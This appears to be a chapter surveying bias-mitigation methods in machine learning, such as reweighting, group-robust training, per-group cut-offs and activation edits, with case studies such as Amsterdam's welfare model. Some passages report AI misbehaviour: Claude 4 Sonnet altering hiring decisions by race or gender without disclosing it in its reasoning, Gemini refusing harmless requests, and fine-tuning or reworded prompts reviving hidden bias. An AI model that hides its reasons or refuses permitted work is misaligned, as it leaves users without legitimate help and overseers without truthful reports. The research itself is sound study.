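Reweighting suits a dataset that has sound labels but the wrong mix of people. It needs no new data, but the result then depends heavily on the examples with large weights. When an analyst estimates an average, examples with weights $w_i$ are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. The 10,000 pneumonia scans, weighted by 0.2 and 1.8 to match the city, are worth about 6,100. If a group has only a few examples, large weights also magnify whatever is odd about those few.

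Some developers use weights for a different purpose, which is to remove a link between group and label. Each example from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied for jobs, and the employer hired 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Reweighting gives hired women and rejected men a weight of 1.25, and hired men and rejected women a weight of 0.83, which brings both weighted hiring rates to 50%. This method assumes that the original difference was unjustified. It also doesn't change any labels, so a good candidate whom the employer wrongly rejected is still labelled a bad one.

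Wrong labels need correcting or replacing, as with the health-care software, whose measured bias fell sharply once it no longer predicted cost alone.

When a group has very few examples, the obvious remedy is to collect more, but that can be slow. *BRIDGE the Gap* compared some substitutes on the California science test. The researchers added twenty top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each question, obtained in one of four ways. Averaged over the five questions, the results were:

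| Twenty added answers | Bias amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers by GPT-4o | 1.31 |
| New genuine answers | 0.90 |
| BRIDGE | 0.67 |

BRIDGE uses GPT-4o to rewrite the scientific content of another student's top answer in the style of an English learner. A second model discards rewrites that look artificial. The method assumes that style and content are separable, which would not hold for an essay that tests the writing itself. The results varied a lot between training runs, and on one question all four kinds of addition increased amplification.

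### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of the average loss, Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. On Waterbirds, the four groups are the combinations of bird and background.

A large network can memorise the training images, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups and leaves almost nothing for this objective to improve. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on new images rose from 60.0% to only 76.9%. On a second dataset, of celebrity faces, it stayed at 41.1%.

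Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters, a form of regularisation that makes memorising harder. The penalty and the group-robust objective worked only in combination. Together they reached 84.6%, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, presumably because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and relied more on the background.

Because models tend to generalise worse on small groups, a further adjustment added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is nearly eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

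Simpler methods do about as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) discarded training images until every group was the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained a network normally, then refitted only its final layer on a small set with equal groups. This works if the network has learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight.

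| Study | Ordinary training | Remedy | Worst-group accuracy after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | Group-robust objective, penalty and adjustment | 90.5% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | Group-robust objective | 87.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | Equal-sized groups | 89.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | Last-layer retraining | 92.9% |

The scores for ordinary training differ by 25 points on the same benchmark, mostly because some teams tuned it more carefully than others, so gains in different rows are not comparable. Last-layer retraining also had an advantage because it learned from extra images that the other methods used only for tuning. The fairest comparison is within Idrissi and colleagues' study, where the results for balancing and the group-robust objective were too similar to show which was better.

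All of these methods need someone to identify the shortcut and label at least some images by group. Balancing bird types across backgrounds would not stop a model from relying on a photographer's watermark that nobody had noticed.

### Correcting the outputs

Zhao and colleagues left their image models as they were and adjusted the predictions. For cooking, let $M$ and $W$ be the numbers of images that the model labels as showing a man and a woman cooking, and let $b^*$ be men's share of the cooks in the training data. They required

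$$b^* - \gamma \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^* + \gamma,$$

with a margin $\gamma$ of 0.05. Men were 33% of the cooks in training, so they had to be between 28% and 38% in the predictions. Every activity had a similar constraint, and the algorithm tried to meet them all:

1. Label each image separately, as usual.
2. If men's share of the cooks is too low, raise the score for "man" relative to "woman" by some amount $\lambda$ in every cooking image.
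3. Label the images again and update $\lambda$, for up to 100 rounds.

Images with close scores change labels first. If an image scores 2.0 for a woman cooking and 1.8 for a man, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 changes its label, but an image that scores 5.0 and 1.0 keeps its label.

On the test images, average amplification fell by 40.5% for imSitu's activities, from 0.042 to 0.025, and by 47.5% for MS-COCO's objects, from 0.040 to 0.021. Accuracy hardly changed. But 102 activities still fell outside the margin, down from 149, and men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

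The method needs a large batch of images before it can label any of them, and it assumes that new images resemble the training images. It is designed to match the balance in the training data, so it would preserve any stereotype already there.

When a model gives scores, a developer can use a separate cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose these cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity. Suppose qualified applicants average 60 on a hiring test in one group and 55 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A cut-off of 60 passes half of the qualified applicants in the first group but only 31% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 55 makes the rates equal, but an applicant who scores 57 now passes or fails depending on their group.

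American employers cannot use this remedy, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose test fails the four-fifths rule usually has to look for another test that predicts job performance equally well but has a smaller gap between groups.

### Instructions and internal edits

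The easiest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. In early hiring experiments, this removed almost all measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked in more realistic conditions. They gave models résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender, along with one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles.

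With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then kept the same anti-bias instructions but added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed Meta's statements about diversity.

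Asking the leading models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. At each layer, they compared average activations for prompts about Black people and about White people, and took the difference as a "race direction" $u$, rescaled to length 1. The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far an activation $v$ lies along this direction. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' averages:

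$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the averages are 2 and 4, activations at 4.2 and 1.9 both move to 3. The same calculation applies to every applicant, whatever their group. The researchers did this for gender too.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network at a historically Black college. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The evidence for the edit is much stronger than the evidence for the instructions, but it covers only four open models, and a company that rents a closed model cannot edit its activations.

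A later experiment on recommendations had a worse result. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to suggest films, books or games to a user, changing only a stated trait such as the user's gender. They then removed the gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to it. In Qwen3-32B, the internal difference between male and female users fell to about an eighth of its original size, but the difference between their film recommendations rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. The difference in recommendations also rose in the other two cases they measured.

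The type of edit may explain the contrast. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint because removing a direction outright badly damaged some models in their early trials. The type of output may also matter, since a ranked list of ten titles can change in many more ways than a yes-or-no decision. Lu and colleagues recommend prompts over edits where the internal difference is already small, but the benefit they list for prompts is about 5% in nearly every case and is at least partly assumed.

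### Can a suppressed bias return?

A model that makes fair decisions may still carry information that could make them unfair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same finances but names associated with Black or White Americans. The model treated the two sets alike, but the difference between its internal activations for them grew from layer to layer. Adding a magnified copy of that difference at certain middle layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. Pushing White applicants' activations towards the Black average had much more effect than the opposite push. In another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite push had more effect.

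The researchers magnified the difference by up to 40 times, so this test shows what the model could do with the information rather than what it normally does. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence of whether fair behaviour lasts. Adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer made the model consistently biased. They also had another language model revise the prompt repeatedly, which produced wording that disadvantaged Black applicants without openly asking for bias.

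Companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety training. Since most stereotypes seem to form early in pre-training, later training may cover them up without removing them. A company should therefore repeat its bias tests after every round of fine-tuning.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

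Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows that a correction can fail even when a city takes bias seriously. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had already examined fraud-detection systems elsewhere in Europe. Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, had tested its model extensively.

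The city's model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed to need further investigation. It learned from historical data and used 15 data points about each application, according to Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. None of these was a sensitive trait such as nationality or gender, but the first version still treated migrants and men unfairly.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that past cases with serious errors counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. In tests on existing data, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants then had about the same chance of being wrongly flagged. The register entry, written before the pilot results, stated that the model treated groups more equally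 than the current process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than a member of staff at judging which applications to investigate.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on live applications. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, which summarises the findings, reports that the bias had changed direction and was now against Dutch nationals and women. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city concluded the system was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it. This information is public because Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

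A correction can overshoot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an uncorrected model would wrongly flag 30% of migrants and 20% of Dutch nationals in the old cases, and reweighting lowers the migrants' rate by 10 points. If the uncorrected model would wrongly flag only 22% of migrants among new applicants, the same correction lowers their rate to 12%, and Dutch nationals, still at 20%, now fare worse. X-ray networks that were fair in Boston often failed in a similar way at other hospitals. The published accounts do not establish that the correction overshot in this way in Amsterdam, where chance differences between two groups of applicants may also have played a part.

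The city's tests on historical data had given it good reason to expect success, but the pilot served its purpose by exposing the problem on a limited scale, and the city stopped.

### Overcorrection and avoidance

Language models may have overshot in hiring too. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

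Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first reversed the bias and then moved it towards zero. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and did not experiment with training. Their prompts were also short and plain. Karvonen and Marks's results show that a model can pass such a test and still discriminate when the prompt contains realistic details.

The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the researchers had described women with words like "empathetic" and men with words like "decisive". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns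 still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A developer who checked only which applicants got interviews would miss the gap in salary estimates.

Image generators have produced the best-known overcorrections. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for historical figures got pictures such as Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

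The words that OpenAI secretly added to DALL-E 2 prompts carried the same risk. Adding "female" specifies a detail the user left open in a request for a chief executive, but contradicts a request for a medieval pope.

A more selective method has to distinguish between these cases. *EquiSteer* (2026) describes a way to steer an image generator towards equal numbers of men and women when the prompt leaves gender open. Erasing the model's existing gender signal made the results for neutral prompts more balanced, but the model then often failed to follow prompts that specified a gender. Adding a "gate" restored the requested gender and kept most of the balance. A gate that detects stated attributes might still miss implied ones, such as the gender implied by a request for a pope.

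Another response is to remove the feature that caused offence. After Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, Google blocked the app's labels for gorillas and some other primates. Biderman and colleagues cite reporting from 2023 that the app still could not recognise gorillas. The block may be justified because it reliably prevents the insult, but it leaves the original fault in place and removes a function that worked for most pictures.

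### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Suppose a screening model misses 10% of cancers in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2, and each group has 1,000 patients with cancer. Raising Group 1's miss rate to 20% would satisfy equal opportunity, but it would leave another 100 cancers undetected and help nobody in Group 2.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods level down in practice, because they reward equality regardless of how the model achieves it. For example, if scores are more accurate for one group, Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds may have to replace some of that group's decisions with random ones.

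Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that developers can choose better constraints. A hospital could require the model to miss no more than 12% of cancers in any group. Worsening the results for Group 1 would not help it meet that target. The group-robust objective has a similar advantage. Its value depends on the worst-served group, so harming the other group cannot improve it. Under either approach, the better-served group's results may still get worse if that helps the other group. To rule this out, a developer can add a condition that no group may do worse than before.

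Improving the worst rate may also have a drawback. If the hospital lowers the cut-off for Group 2, it will find more cancers but also send more healthy people for biopsies. The objection applies less clearly when places are limited. If a health programme with 100 places admits sicker Black patients, it must turn away healthier White ones, but another patient benefits from each place they lose.

| Cause | Remedy | Known way of failing |
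|---|---|---|
| The wrong mix of people, with sound labels | Collect new data or reweight | A few examples carry most of the weight, or the population changes |
| Very few examples from a group | Collect or generate more | Copies and paraphrases add little and can increase amplification |
| Wrong labels or a poor proxy | Relabel, or predict something else | New raters repeat the old judgements |
| A known shortcut | Group-robust training, balancing or last-layer retraining | The network memorises the exceptions, or other shortcuts remain |
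| Amplification from choosing the likeliest label | Corpus-level constraints | The outputs keep the imbalance in the training data |
| Unequal error rates at a single cut-off | A separate cut-off for each group | Illegal in American hiring, and people with the same score get different decisions |
| A language model that responds to race or gender | Anti-bias instructions | Realistic details in the prompt bring the bias back |
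| A language model that responds to race or gender | Edits to activations | Impossible without access to the model's internals, and some edits make outputs less equal |
| An image generator with a skewed default | Added words or steering | The correction overrides what the user asked for |
| An offensive label | Block the label | Users lose the function, and the fault remains |
| A gap between groups | A requirement of equal rates | The gap closes because one group is served worse |
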